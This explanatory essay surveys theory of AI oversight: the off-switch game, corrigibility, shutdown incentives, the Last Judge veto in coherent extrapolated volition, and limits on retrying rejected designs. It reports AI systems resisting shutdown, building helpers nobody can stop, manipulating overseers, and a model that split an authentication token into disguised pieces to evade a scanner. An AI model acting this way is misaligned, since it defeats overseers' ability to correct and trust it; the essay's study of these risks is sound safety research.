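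Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't always defer to people. They write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. The car shouldn't defer to the toddler, but a much more capable machine might treat every human overseer the same way.

### A machine that is nearly sure

A machine that is certain of what people want gains nothing by deferring to them. If Rob knows that the hotel is worth 50 to Alice, booking it and asking a perfect judge are both worth 50, and any chance that the judge makes a mistake makes asking worse.

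Neth shows that being nearly certain has almost the same effect. Suppose Rob expects the hotel to be worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking Alice first would be worth 40.5 if she were never wrong. If she is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The table gives the same calculation for other ranges.

| What Rob thinks the hotel could be worth | Booking at once | Asking a perfect judge | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
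|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| Exactly 50 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Asking Alice can make Rob worse off because a binding refusal takes away his choice, even though the information itself does no harm. Suppose the range is −10 to 90 and Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If she refuses, Rob should conclude that there is an 84 per cent chance that she doesn't want the hotel. But she would lose only 5 points on average if she doesn't want it and gain 45 if she does, so Rob would still expect booking to be worth almost 3 points, and would book whatever she said if the choice were his. A machine in this position has a reason not to submit its plan to anyone who could stop it.

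One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, because if its estimate of Alice's tastes is accurate, she does better on average when it books without asking. Neth answers that designers turned to the off-switch game because they can't write down exactly what people want, and the machine was supposed to make up for this by asking. If it asks only when its initial estimate leaves enough doubt, the designers have to get that estimate right, which is probably as hard as writing down what people want. A badly calibrated Rob could book hotels that Alice hates and never find out, because it never asks. Neth applies this to one of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A sufficiently confident machine might carry out the plan without consulting anyone.

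Neth also argues that some machines might avoid learning what people think, even when the information is free. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the machine maximises its average result and is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse evidence that could mislead it, and in many realistic cases exact updating takes more computation than any computer can do. This objection seems less pressing than the one about mistakes, because designers could avoid building unusually cautious machines, but ordinary human error would still be enough to make a confident machine stop asking.

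### When human and machine know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that a machine may do better not to ask the person, even if it shares her goals completely and she always chooses rationally.

In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of these versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

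| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code she is approving. She refuses if her computer runs 1.0, because the average result would be −1, and approves if it runs 2.0, because the average would be 2. This arrangement is worth 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, she knows that any code she is asked to approve is for 2.0, so she approves it only if it will work. This arrangement is worth 1.75.

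The assistant isn't betraying her, since it leaves her the decision that could crash her computer and makes only the one that could at worst waste an attempt. She might well have chosen this arrangement herself, much as programmers let an agent run harmless commands without approval. But she would do better if the assistant told her which code it had. She could then approve the two combinations that work and refuse the others, which is worth 2.

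Garber and colleagues prove that the machine loses nothing by always deferring to the person if it can tell her everything it has observed, and that it never needs to defer if she can tell it everything she has observed. Partial improvements in information have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about all code when the person knows only roughly which version she has. When she knows exactly, it asks only about the riskier code. A request is then a sign that the code is risky, and she can make better use of that sign because she knows her version.

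A superintelligence would probably know a great deal that it couldn't explain to any overseer. The game's argument for deferring to humans would then be weakest for the systems whose plans could do the most damage.

### Corrigibility

In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it expects the human's judgement to be good enough. Some theorists want a system that defers even when it expects the human to be wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, although a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. A corrigible system would let its creators go ahead even if they were mistaken about what needed correcting.

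Thorstad lists their four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down as it evolves. A system could obey every human refusal and still not be corrigible if, for example, it described a risky plan in soothing terms, or kept working when the approval software had crashed and was letting everything through.

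One simple approach is to make a system indifferent to being shut down, but this works only if the reward for a shutdown is exactly right. Suppose an agent scores 100 points for finishing a job and nothing if someone stops it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will, disabling the off button gains it 20 points on average. Its designers could remove this incentive by awarding 100 points for a shutdown as well. With 90 points the agent would still have a reason to resist, and with 110 it would do better to press the button itself, or to behave so badly that someone else does. The right reward can also change during the job. If the job goes badly and the agent now expects only 60 points for finishing, 100 points for a shutdown is too many.

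Utility indifference sets the agent's reward for being stopped equal to the reward it would expect if nobody stopped it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that calculates this reward when the agent reaches a point where someone could press the stop button. (CIRL is the wider theory behind the off-switch game.) The agent may therefore still have a reason to avoid reaching that point, or to turn itself into a system with no button.

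In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad sets out. Under six assumptions about how an agent makes choices, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

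Thorstad suggests that preferences can depend on what people ask for. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but it drops the food when he tells it to. A machine might similarly prefer to finish its job unless someone asks it to stop. Such a machine would obey a veto but might still avoid one, just as a dog that always obeys "drop it" may learn to eat where nobody can see.

### Passing the property on to successors

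A system that accepts correction could still build one that doesn't. If a user stops an agent but the helper programs it started keep running, stopping the agent achieves very little. A model that helps design its successor raises the same problem on a larger scale, so Soares and colleagues require the shutdown behaviour to carry over whenever a system creates new subsystems or modifies itself. They concluded in 2015 that nobody had yet shown a proposal to meet all their requirements.

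Indifference is a particularly poor solution here. An indifferent agent has no reason to resist a shutdown, but it also has no reason to make one possible. If a helper program costs 10 cents to run with a stop button and 9 cents without, the agent will leave out the button to save the cent. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that Soares and colleagues proved this of their own indifferent agent, which would accept no loss, however small, to preserve the shutdown behaviour in its successors. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, finds that such agents don't prepare for an instruction to shut down, and so may build helpers that nobody can stop.

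*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a design meant to avoid this. Its agent has an incentive to protect its own reward function, the formula that scores its results. The shutdown behaviour is part of that formula, so any successor the agent builds should have it too. But the proof holds only if the rest of the formula doesn't reward the agent for interfering with the button and the builders take some physical precautions. Designers who write the formula themselves could at least check it for such rewards. That check would be much harder for a model that learns its goals in training.

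The off-switch game gives a machine a reason to build a successor that also defers to humans. A successor that asks Alice before booking a hotel is worth 18 points to her, and one that books without asking is worth 10. But this reason can disappear within a generation. Suppose Alice is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and Rob can build a successor that will know her tastes much better and propose only hotels worth between −10 and 90 to her. A successor that asks is then worth about 38.5 points, and one that books at once is worth 40. Since Rob's only goal is to benefit Alice, it now has a reason to build a successor that doesn't ask. A corrigible machine would have to build one that does, even though Alice would get slightly worse hotels.

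### Managing the people who hold the veto

A system could also leave the override button working but make sure that nobody wants to press it. Clark argues that any system that treats its goal as settled has a reason to do this. By "settled" he means that the system places no value on people correcting its goal or its mistakes in pursuing it. An override would then only interfere with the goal, so the more likely it is, the less the system can expect to achieve, whatever its goal.

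Clark concedes that this is almost true by definition. His more interesting claim is that a system whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by killing the people it is supposed to benefit, but could make itself hard to replace or feed its overseers comforting information, so that they keep their veto but never use it.

If an AI's goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, harm to the overseers would count for very little, because there are so few of them. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people in AI companies and regulators hold the veto, out of 8.1 billion. Even if manipulation destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only about 0.00025 per cent. The system would better achieve its goal by manipulating them if escaping their control improved total welfare, as the system measures it, by more than that.

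This calculation includes only the harm to the overseers. If everyone is worse off when nobody can effectively refuse the system's decisions, the harm is as widespread as the benefit, and Clark accepts that his result then fails. The result also fails if the system expects its overseers to catch enough of its mistakes, because it would lose those corrections if it manipulated the overseers. Clark doesn't estimate how much a system would gain by manipulation, so he identifies a possible motive but doesn't show that it would be strong enough to matter.

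Clark revised the preprint through 45 rounds of criticism by panels of AI models, which he says is "not a claim of peer review". He also warns that agreement among such models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, because the models have similar training. The panels' reviews are therefore little reason to trust the argument, but its main steps are simple enough to check without them.

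Clark conjectures that AI systems treat their goals as settled by default, though he admits that current evidence is against him. Tests of models from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most stop when clearly told to, but a few sometimes carry on. Thorstad considers this too little evidence to predict what a system would do when a catastrophe was at stake.

Clark's distinction between trust and manipulation is useful even without that conjecture. Both lead an overseer to refuse less often, so she can't tell them apart by counting her refusals. He calls it trust if she accurately understands what the system does and still chooses not to intervene, and manipulation if the system has distorted her understanding. A system could do this without planning to escape control, for example through the kind of poor reporting that helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

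## Why would a reviewer be allowed only a yes or a no?

A reviewer who can change a proposal may end up making the decision herself. This is harmless when an editor rewrites a paragraph of AI-generated text, but a reviewer who can rewrite a plan for humanity's future could impose her own wishes on everyone. The "Last Judge" in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would look at such a plan and answer only yes or no.

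### The plan the judge would review

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought longer. By "volition" he means what people would want if they understood their situation better. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is to have box B. The superintelligence would extrapolate, or predict, the volitions of everyone alive, allowing for how their values would change as they learned more, argued with one another and became more like the people they wish they were. It would then act only where these predictions agreed, or "cohered". It might prevent a plague, for example, but leave people to disagree about music.

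Yudkowsky preferred coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to a list of values because he expected any list to contain mistakes. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. CEV is also only a starting point, because the system could rewrite its own rules or shut itself down if people would want that on reflection.

The shutdown rule is a weak safeguard against a mistake in the extrapolation. A system that wrongly predicts what people want may also wrongly predict whether they want it to stop. A person who looks at the result is more likely to catch the mistake, because her judgement doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

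### To look or not to look

The programmers could launch the system without looking at the future it predicts, but then a hidden mistake could kill everyone. If they look first, they may dislike what they see and adjust the system until it predicts a future they prefer.

To decide what programmers should be free to do, Yudkowsky asks what he would want from programmers whose values he finds appalling. He imagines members of al-Qaeda building a superintelligence who sincerely want to avoid mistakes. If the superintelligence predicted that everyone would end up an atheist, he would rather the programmers didn't find out, because they would be tempted to meddle. He tries to follow the advice he would give them, since his own values may contain mistakes he can't see.

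Arbital's later reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the same dilemma for the ancient Greeks. If they had programmed their values directly into a superintelligence, they would have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they build a CEV system instead. If they look at its prediction, they may be horrified that nobody in the future dies gloriously, and override it. If they refuse to look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips.

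The article calls this a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, which here means the temptation for the people running the system to take control of the future. Looking at the output makes the system safer, because the programmers can find and correct errors, but it also shows them what they would gain by cheating.

### One bit of information

The Last Judge is a compromise in which the programmers would choose a tolerant, broad-minded person to look at the predicted outcome and return a 1 or a 0. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a judge would be necessary and hoped that a better theory of safe AI would settle the question. He also warned that a judge would be hard to set up safely. If there is a judge, it acts as an approval gate, because nothing happens until the judge says yes.

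A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A judge who returned seven bits could pick one of 128 possible futures (2⁷ = 128), and with 20 bits she could pick one of about a million. With one bit, she can only choose between the predicted future and the fallback.

Yudkowsky's rule is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thinks nobody on the project has the right to adjust a running CEV system, because that would amount to taking over the world, but that anyone may refuse to take part. The programmers can therefore vote to shut the system down, or leave that decision to a Last Judge, at any time before they irrevocably set it in motion.

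A yes-or-no vote leaves most of the power with whoever writes the proposal, as Romer and Rosenthal showed. Yudkowsky wants the writer to have that power because a working CEV system would propose what humanity wants, and the judge is there in case the system doesn't work.

A judge who can only say yes or no can still favour her own tastes. A Greek judge could reject every future that lacked glorious deaths, and if the programmers kept bringing her new futures, her refusals would gradually steer the outcome. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky would allow only about three tries.

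He also argues that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before. This is true only if the world would otherwise stay the same. Yudkowsky himself expected that cheaper computing power would make it easier every year for careless teams to build something lethal. If such a team is a month behind, refusing a good plan could be as deadly as approving a bad one.

### What the programmers don't find out

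Arbital adds that after a refusal, no other information should reach the programmers. For example, it suggests the judge could volunteer to sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

If the judge says only yes or no, the programmers can't learn what the rejected future was like. Suppose the judge refuses because of a programming error but mentions that everyone in the predicted future was an atheist. Religious programmers could then correct the error and quietly make a second change to prevent that. If they know only that the answer was no, they can still meddle, but they don't know which change would get them what they want.

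Secrecy also makes it easier for people with different values to support the same project. Arbital compares them to two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program an estimate into an AI, but both might agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Agreement is easier before the AI has an answer, or if the answer stays secret. Similarly, two religious groups might both support a CEV system because each believes it would prove them right. If people learned that it favoured one group, the other would have a reason to sabotage it.

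The judge might also need to be kept apart from the programmers because of what she has seen. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain material capable of taking over the mind of someone who looks at it. If this happened to a judge who could write a report, she might pass the harm on to the programmers. If she can only answer yes or no, the worst she can do is approve a disaster.

The drawback of a yes-or-no answer is that the programmers learn very little from a failure. Suppose the system has 100 components and one of them is faulty. To identify it, the programmers would need about seven bits from the judge, but they get only one. They can't even be sure that there is a fault, because the judge may have refused a sound plan. Letting her give a longer answer would solve this problem, but she could also use the same seven bits to steer the system by choosing among 128 futures.

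OpenAI knew which faults had led it to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, so it knew what to work on next, whereas a team that had received only a no would have had to guess what to fix.

Programmers could reduce this drawback by finding most of their mistakes before the judge sees anything. Yudkowsky expected them to spend years adjusting the system, and he wanted it to stop safely or call a programmer whenever its predictions became too uncertain. Programmers could also test the system on cases like Fred's boxes, where the right answer is known and nobody is tempted to change it. But a system that predicts Fred's choice correctly might still make a disastrous mistake about eight billion people over a thousand years.

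The explosives create another problem, which Arbital doesn't discuss. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the plan would kill everyone. She has a 70 per cent chance of surviving if she approves it and none if she refuses. If she wants to live, she therefore has a reason to approve almost any plan. A judge who was willing to die might still refuse, but it seems unwise to make refusal fatal to the only person who can refuse. The programmers could isolate her after a refusal instead, though she might eventually talk.

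### Letting everyone see the answer

Goertzel (2005), an early critic, thought that the judge should be able to say more than yes or no. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, he imagines that well-informed minds end up with one of a few very different outlooks, and that a person's surroundings strongly influence which one they reach. Suppose the system finds that 40 per cent of people would probably reach the first outlook, 35 per cent the second and 25 per cent the third. A judge might think it unfair to give the whole future to the first group. She might prefer to divide the universe's resources 40:35:25, but she can't propose this with a yes or a no. Goertzel concedes that this division might be a bad idea, because none of the three groups may want it.

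Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed showing everyone the results instead. Humanity would study the first extrapolation, and the system would then extrapolate the wishes of people who had studied it. Humanity would study the second result, and so on, until successive results roughly agreed. Goertzel offered this mainly for amusement and did not think it would solve the problem.

This would help people learn from mistakes, because billions of them could look for errors. But it would remove the protection against moral hazard, because every group would know whether it was about to win or lose. Agreement between rounds would also be weak evidence that the system was right. People might adopt the future values a machine predicted for them because they had read the prediction, and the next prediction would then match the first even if the first was wrong. Yudkowsky had a similar worry, and thought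 a CEV system should not even show people its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies.

### Should the past have a veto over the future?

Yudkowsky objects to his own idea by asking whether "the past" should "have a veto over the future". He imagines showing the America of 2000 to someone from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would still be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Other people would be horrified that the federal government had imposed abolition on every state. He thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify people today, because moral progress will have changed things they take for granted.

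If so, a judge's horror is very weak evidence of whether the system has gone wrong. Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, and she would be horrified by every bad future and 95 per cent of good ones. Her horror would raise the probability that the future is bad from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

Refusing a good future can also do great harm. If a judge in 1800 had refused the world of 2000, and the fallback had been to keep things as they were, slavery would have continued.

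The judge would do better to ignore her discomfort and look for signs that the system has failed outright. Even an easily shocked judge from 1800 could tell the America of 2000 from a solar system full of paperclips. Yudkowsky at one point describes the judge's task as checking that the answer makes sense.

Less obvious cases would be much harder to judge. Yudkowsky imagines a future in which babies never grow into human adults, because people have come to think it wrong to push them that way. The judge would see weeping parents and read learned justifications for what happened to their children. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this future, but says that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get at least one wrong. Choosing a more tolerant judge wouldn't solve this, because she would approve more bad futures as well as more good ones.

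Yudkowsky also considered a rule, which he later treated as optional, that would give people's distant future selves a veto over the present. Their predicted wishes could easily prevent something but could rarely require anything. For example, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people will one day treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands. The AI should then stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but it shouldn't make people eat more of them. This resembles the case for a Last Judge, since a person needs to understand less to prevent one thing than to choose everything that happens instead.

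### Refusals that don't stop the launch

Thomas Cederborg mainly worries that designers might succeed in giving an AI the goal they chose, but that the goal would turn out to be terrible. He had already found a problem of this kind in a version of CEV that borrowed an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this version, delegates would negotiate on everyone's behalf, and if they failed to agree, one delegate picked at random would decide everything.

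Yudkowsky explains the problem in a note added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people genuinely want everyone else to live in a hell 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If negotiations fail and the fallback is a random choice, the other 99 per cent can expect at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in exchange for being left alone. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a terrible fallback lets one side demand almost anything. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject a random choice as the fallback. He also agreed that anyone who might miss the point, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably clever enough to build a CEV system.

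Cederborg (2023), in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that such mistakes remain urgent even with a Last Judge who could say no, because designers can't count on the veto. The off switch might not work when the judge tries to use it. Reckless people who are sure they have found the right goal might remove it. Careful people might also disable it if the judge kept refusing and they feared a rival was about to launch something worse.

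The careful team's decision could be reasonable. Suppose the team is 95 per cent sure that its design is good, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the switch is stuck on "no", and knows that a working switch is always correct. After one refusal, the team should be about 69 per cent sure that the switch is stuck. If it submits a different design and gets another refusal, the figure rises to about 98 per cent, provided that the two designs are equally likely to be good and a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in the other more or less likely.

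But if both designs rest on the same hidden mistake, the second refusal is no evidence that the switch is stuck, and the figure should stay at 69 per cent. Cederborg is particularly worried about mistaken assumptions that nobody has thought to examine, and several designs from the same team could easily share one.

The one-bit limit makes this problem worse. A judge who could explain her refusals could show the team that the switch was working, but she has to keep her reasons secret. That makes it easier for a frightened team to dismiss a warning as a malfunction and launch. Cederborg's alternative is more research into which goals are safe. If the team learned that all its designs were bad, it might still have no good options, but it could at least try another way of stopping its rival.

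### When the judge is also extrapolated

Cederborg then considers a judge whose mind is itself extrapolated, unlike the 2004 proposal, where the judge is an ordinary person. An extrapolated judge is appealing because it might understand a future that would bewilder anyone alive today. Arbital describes a related check, an up-or-down vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors.

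Suppose the designers want a wiser version of a man called Steve, but they make a subtle mistake about what a human mind is. The computer extrapolates a mind that resembles Steve's but isn't human, and that is intelligent enough to know it isn't. This mind dislikes the AI's goal, but it approves the launch because it doesn't feel entitled to interfere with a human decision. The real Steve wouldn't have this scruple, but he doesn't object either, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the goal or the extrapolated mind. The AI doesn't intervene, because the designers' mistake gives it no reason to abandon its goal.

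Cederborg shows how it could backfire to accept an extrapolated judge only if the judge approves of the method that produced it. If there are ten ways of extrapolating Steve, six might produce a mind that sees a flaw in the method and rejects the method. The other four might produce a mind that either misses the flaw or approves simply because the method produced a mind like itself. The precaution would remove all six critics. If the same flaw affected the AI's goal, the designers would have discarded the only judges who would have refused to launch the AI.

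An extrapolated judge may fail for the same reason as the system it is checking, so its approval adds little. An ordinary judge doesn't have this weakness, but she may be horrified by a good future or unable to understand a bad one.

The 2004 proposal also has an answer to part of Cederborg's argument. Its judge sees the predicted outcome, so she may not need to understand why the AI's goal is bad. If Steve saw fanatics torturing their enemies, he could refuse the plan without knowing anything about extrapolation. But the prediction would have to be accurate and clear enough for him to recognise the torture. Since it would come from the system under review, a mistake in that system might also leave the torture out of the prediction.

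### What Cederborg does and doesn't claim

Cederborg argues that designers shouldn't rely on a Last Judge for safety, not that having one is a bad idea. He compares the judge to a seatbelt. Wearing a seatbelt is sensible, but a driver who thinks it makes every crash harmless would be safer without it.

A team could make the driver's mistake even with a very good judge. Suppose it would launch a system without a judge only if the chance of disaster was below 1 per cent. It then appoints a judge who catches nine out of ten disasters. The team feels safer and submits a system with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The chance that a disaster gets past her is 2 per cent, at least twice what the team would have accepted without her. If the team had kept its original standard, she would have reduced the risk to below 0.1 per cent.

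Cederborg also compares the judge to a car's brakes, which might let a driver avoid an ordinary crash and then reach somewhere far more dangerous. A judge could stop systems with programming errors and so give designers time to build one that works perfectly but pursues a terrible goal. He suspects that a judge would probably help an ordinary person if the AI's goal gave that person real influence over how it treated them. He thinks the harm could easily outweigh the benefit without that influence.

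This argument works only if the judge catches programming errors but approves the terrible goal. That is plausible for the extrapolated version of Steve, which felt unable to overrule human choices. It is less plausible for an ordinary judge who sees the outcome clearly, because she would probably refuse a future full of torture whatever had caused it. But Cederborg's case against relying on a judge requires only that she might fail, and he admits that the research he recommends might fail too.

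## When may a rejected decision be run again?

If a system's builders may retry without limit, a refusal only delays them. Yudkowsky therefore set a rough limit on attempts in the 2004 essay that proposed the Last Judge. Programmers who rejected the result of a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) system could extrapolate something else, such as an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them "at least three tries", mainly because three is the traditional number, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

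### How much influence each try adds

Someone who can choose freely among n outcomes has log₂ n bits of influence. Three tries therefore give about 1.6 bits, and sixteen give 4, because 2⁴ = 16. Yudkowsky thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen solutions looking for a good one, and he would call it gerrymandering if they were looking for one that suited them especially well.

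Suppose 5 per cent of the futures the system might predict contain the glorious deaths in battle that the Greek judge wants. Her chance of getting such a future is 5 per cent with one try, 14 per cent with three and 56 per cent with sixteen.

The bit count is an upper limit, because a judge usually sees the futures one at a time and can't return to one she has refused. With three futures, her best strategy is then to refuse the first and accept the next one that beats it. This gets her favourite only half the time, whereas she could always pick it if she saw all three together.

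Yudkowsky thought it might be better to continue past the limit, despite complaints of gerrymandering, than to give up and let humanity perish. But he also thought that even one failure meant the team had demanded too little of itself and should rethink its whole strategy before trying again.

### What passes after a refusal

Arbital argues that if a project needed a dozen tries to define CEV, something would be extremely wrong with how it produces answers. The attempt that finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

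How serious this problem is depends on what the builders do between attempts. Suppose half of all candidate models are bad, and the reviewer passes every good one but misses 10 per cent of the bad ones. On the first try, there is a 50 per cent chance that the builders release a good model, a 5 per cent chance that they release a bad one, and a 45 per cent chance that the reviewer refuses. About 9.1 per cent of releases are therefore bad (5 out of 55).

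If the builders instead replace a refused candidate with a new one whose quality is independent of the first, the chance of a bad release rises from 5 to 7.25 per cent, because the 45 per cent of cases that get another try add 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 points. The chance of a good release rises in the same proportion, so the bad share of releases stays at 9.1 per cent.

The result is much worse if the builders revise the refused candidate. Every refused candidate in this example is bad, since the reviewer passes all the good ones. Suppose the revision removes the flaw half the time and hides it from the reviewer's test the other half. All the revised candidates then pass, and 27.5 per cent of releases are bad.

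| What the builders do | Good release | Bad release | No release | Bad share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one try | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9.1% |
| Discard a refused candidate and make one new one | 72.5% | 7.25% | 20.25% | 9.1% |
| Revise a refused candidate | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 27.5% |

Revising a rejected model produces no more good releases than starting again, and it produces bad releases in cases that would otherwise have ended with no release. The builders can't see this from the test results, because a revised model that passes is as likely to be bad as an untested candidate.

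An AI agent can also retry a single action after a person or program blocks it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to copy other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then made the same attempt with the token split into two disguised pieces, which the program rejoined when it ran.

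### Drawing again or training against the test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a blog post from March 2025, makes a similar comparison for AI training. In its example, only 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100.

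If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* estimates that only about 10 per cent of the models that pass will be aligned. The example assumes that a small change would let a misaligned model pass, and training is likely to find that change. By the post's own account, the 10 per cent is a judgement about how training would behave, whereas the 50 per cent follows from the assumptions.

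The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can, so she will probably find a French speaker. Bob puts the sentence and the prize offer on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

One commenter on the post points out that training ideas aren't independent. Alignment may be fairly easy, so that many of the ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. So even builders who start afresh after each refusal should become more doubtful.

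Suppose that in the earlier example there is an even chance that the builders' approach is unsound and every candidate is bad, and that otherwise half are bad, as before. A model that passes on the first try then has a 23 per cent chance of being bad. Each refusal doubles the odds that the approach is unsound, so the chance rises to 33 per cent on the second try, 47 per cent on the third and 63 per cent on the fourth. By the twelfth it is over 99 per cent, even though nobody has hidden anything.

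These numbers support a limit of about three tries, but a different starting assumption would change that limit. If the builders were rightly 90 per cent sure that their approach was sound, a model that passed would not be more likely bad than good until the seventh try.

### One alternative, chosen in advance

Arbital also describes a procedure that settles in advance what happens after a refusal. It is meant for builders of a CEV system who fear that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish. For example, the extrapolated wishes of 90 per cent of people might favour a world where it is legal to create artificial people and hurt them.

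The system would first work out everyone's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It would then extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed, and use the result to approve or reject everyone's CEV without changing any details. After a rejection, the system would work out a single fallback. This would again start from everyone alive, but would leave out any part of a person's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The system would use the contributors' CEV to approve or reject the fallback too, and after a second rejection the AI would shut down safely.

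Arbital describes this choice of fallback as poetic justice, because someone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others leave out that part of them. The procedure has three possible results, so it gives the contributors at most 1.6 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's three tries. But the contributors have less room to gerrymander, because they can't design the alternative after seeing what they dislike about the original.

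They could still misuse the vote if they were hoping for the fallback. Suppose they rate plans from 0 to 100 and consider anything below 40 too horrible to allow. They rate everyone's CEV at 70, but expect to rate the fallback at 90 because it leaves out people they disagree with. If they take the fallback into account, they will reject a plan they find tolerable. They would then be using a vote meant to block disasters to choose between two acceptable futures.

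Arbital would therefore stop the simulated voters from thinking that the fallback, or a new design after a shutdown, might be better. They would then judge whether the plan is too horrible in itself. But this seems to remove only their hopes about the alternatives, so a voter who expected a shutdown to be fatal might still approve a plan rated at 30.

The procedure also ensures that the people whose wishes the system extrapolates do not worry about the coming vote. Otherwise, the prospect of that vote could influence the plan, much as a model can learn to pass a test.

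Committee members can't be made to forget what they know, but they could judge a model against a written standard before learning whether the developer has a better one ready. An overseer who is only checking for disaster should try not to think about the next proposal, unlike one bargaining for concessions, who should consider it and may refuse an acceptable offer because she expects a better one.

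A more basic weakness is that the procedure limits the machine but not its builders. After the shutdown, Arbital's procedure would let them rethink what to do next or follow another course they had agreed on. If they rethink, they may return with another system and restart the count.

### Repeated looks at trial data

Medical statisticians have a well-developed answer to one part of this problem, which is that a bad candidate with enough chances may eventually get lucky. Researchers often call a trial's result significant if a useless drug would produce one that strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose they look at the data five times, at equal intervals, as patients complete treatment, and stop at the first significant result. A useless drug then has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing to work. (With five separate trials the chance would be about 23 per cent, but here the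 later looks include the earlier patients.)

Researchers usually correct for this by fixing the number of looks before the trial starts and requiring stronger evidence at each one. With five looks, a limit of about 1.6 per cent at each, instead of 5, keeps the overall risk at 5 per cent. Researchers can also set much stricter limits for the early looks, which lets them keep the final limit close to 5 per cent.

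A safety reviewer could use the same approach. If her test misses a bad model 10 per cent of the time and its mistakes are random, a bad model that takes the test three times has a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, she would need a test that misses a bad model only about 3.5 per cent of the time. A stricter test would probably also reject more good models.

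Chance affects tests of AI models because a model may respond differently to the same situation. When OpenAI recreated incidents in which a model had misbehaved, it warned that the model wouldn't necessarily repeat the same action. A single clean result could therefore be luck. But if training has taught a model to pass the test without fixing the flaw, statistical corrections don't help, because the model may pass however strict the limit is.

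### Resubmitting a refused drug

Drug regulators allow repeated attempts and explain their refusals. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that a drug isn't ready for approval, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which ends that round of review. FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) replaced two older kinds of letter with this one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the letter should, when possible, recommend steps the company could take to get the drug approved.

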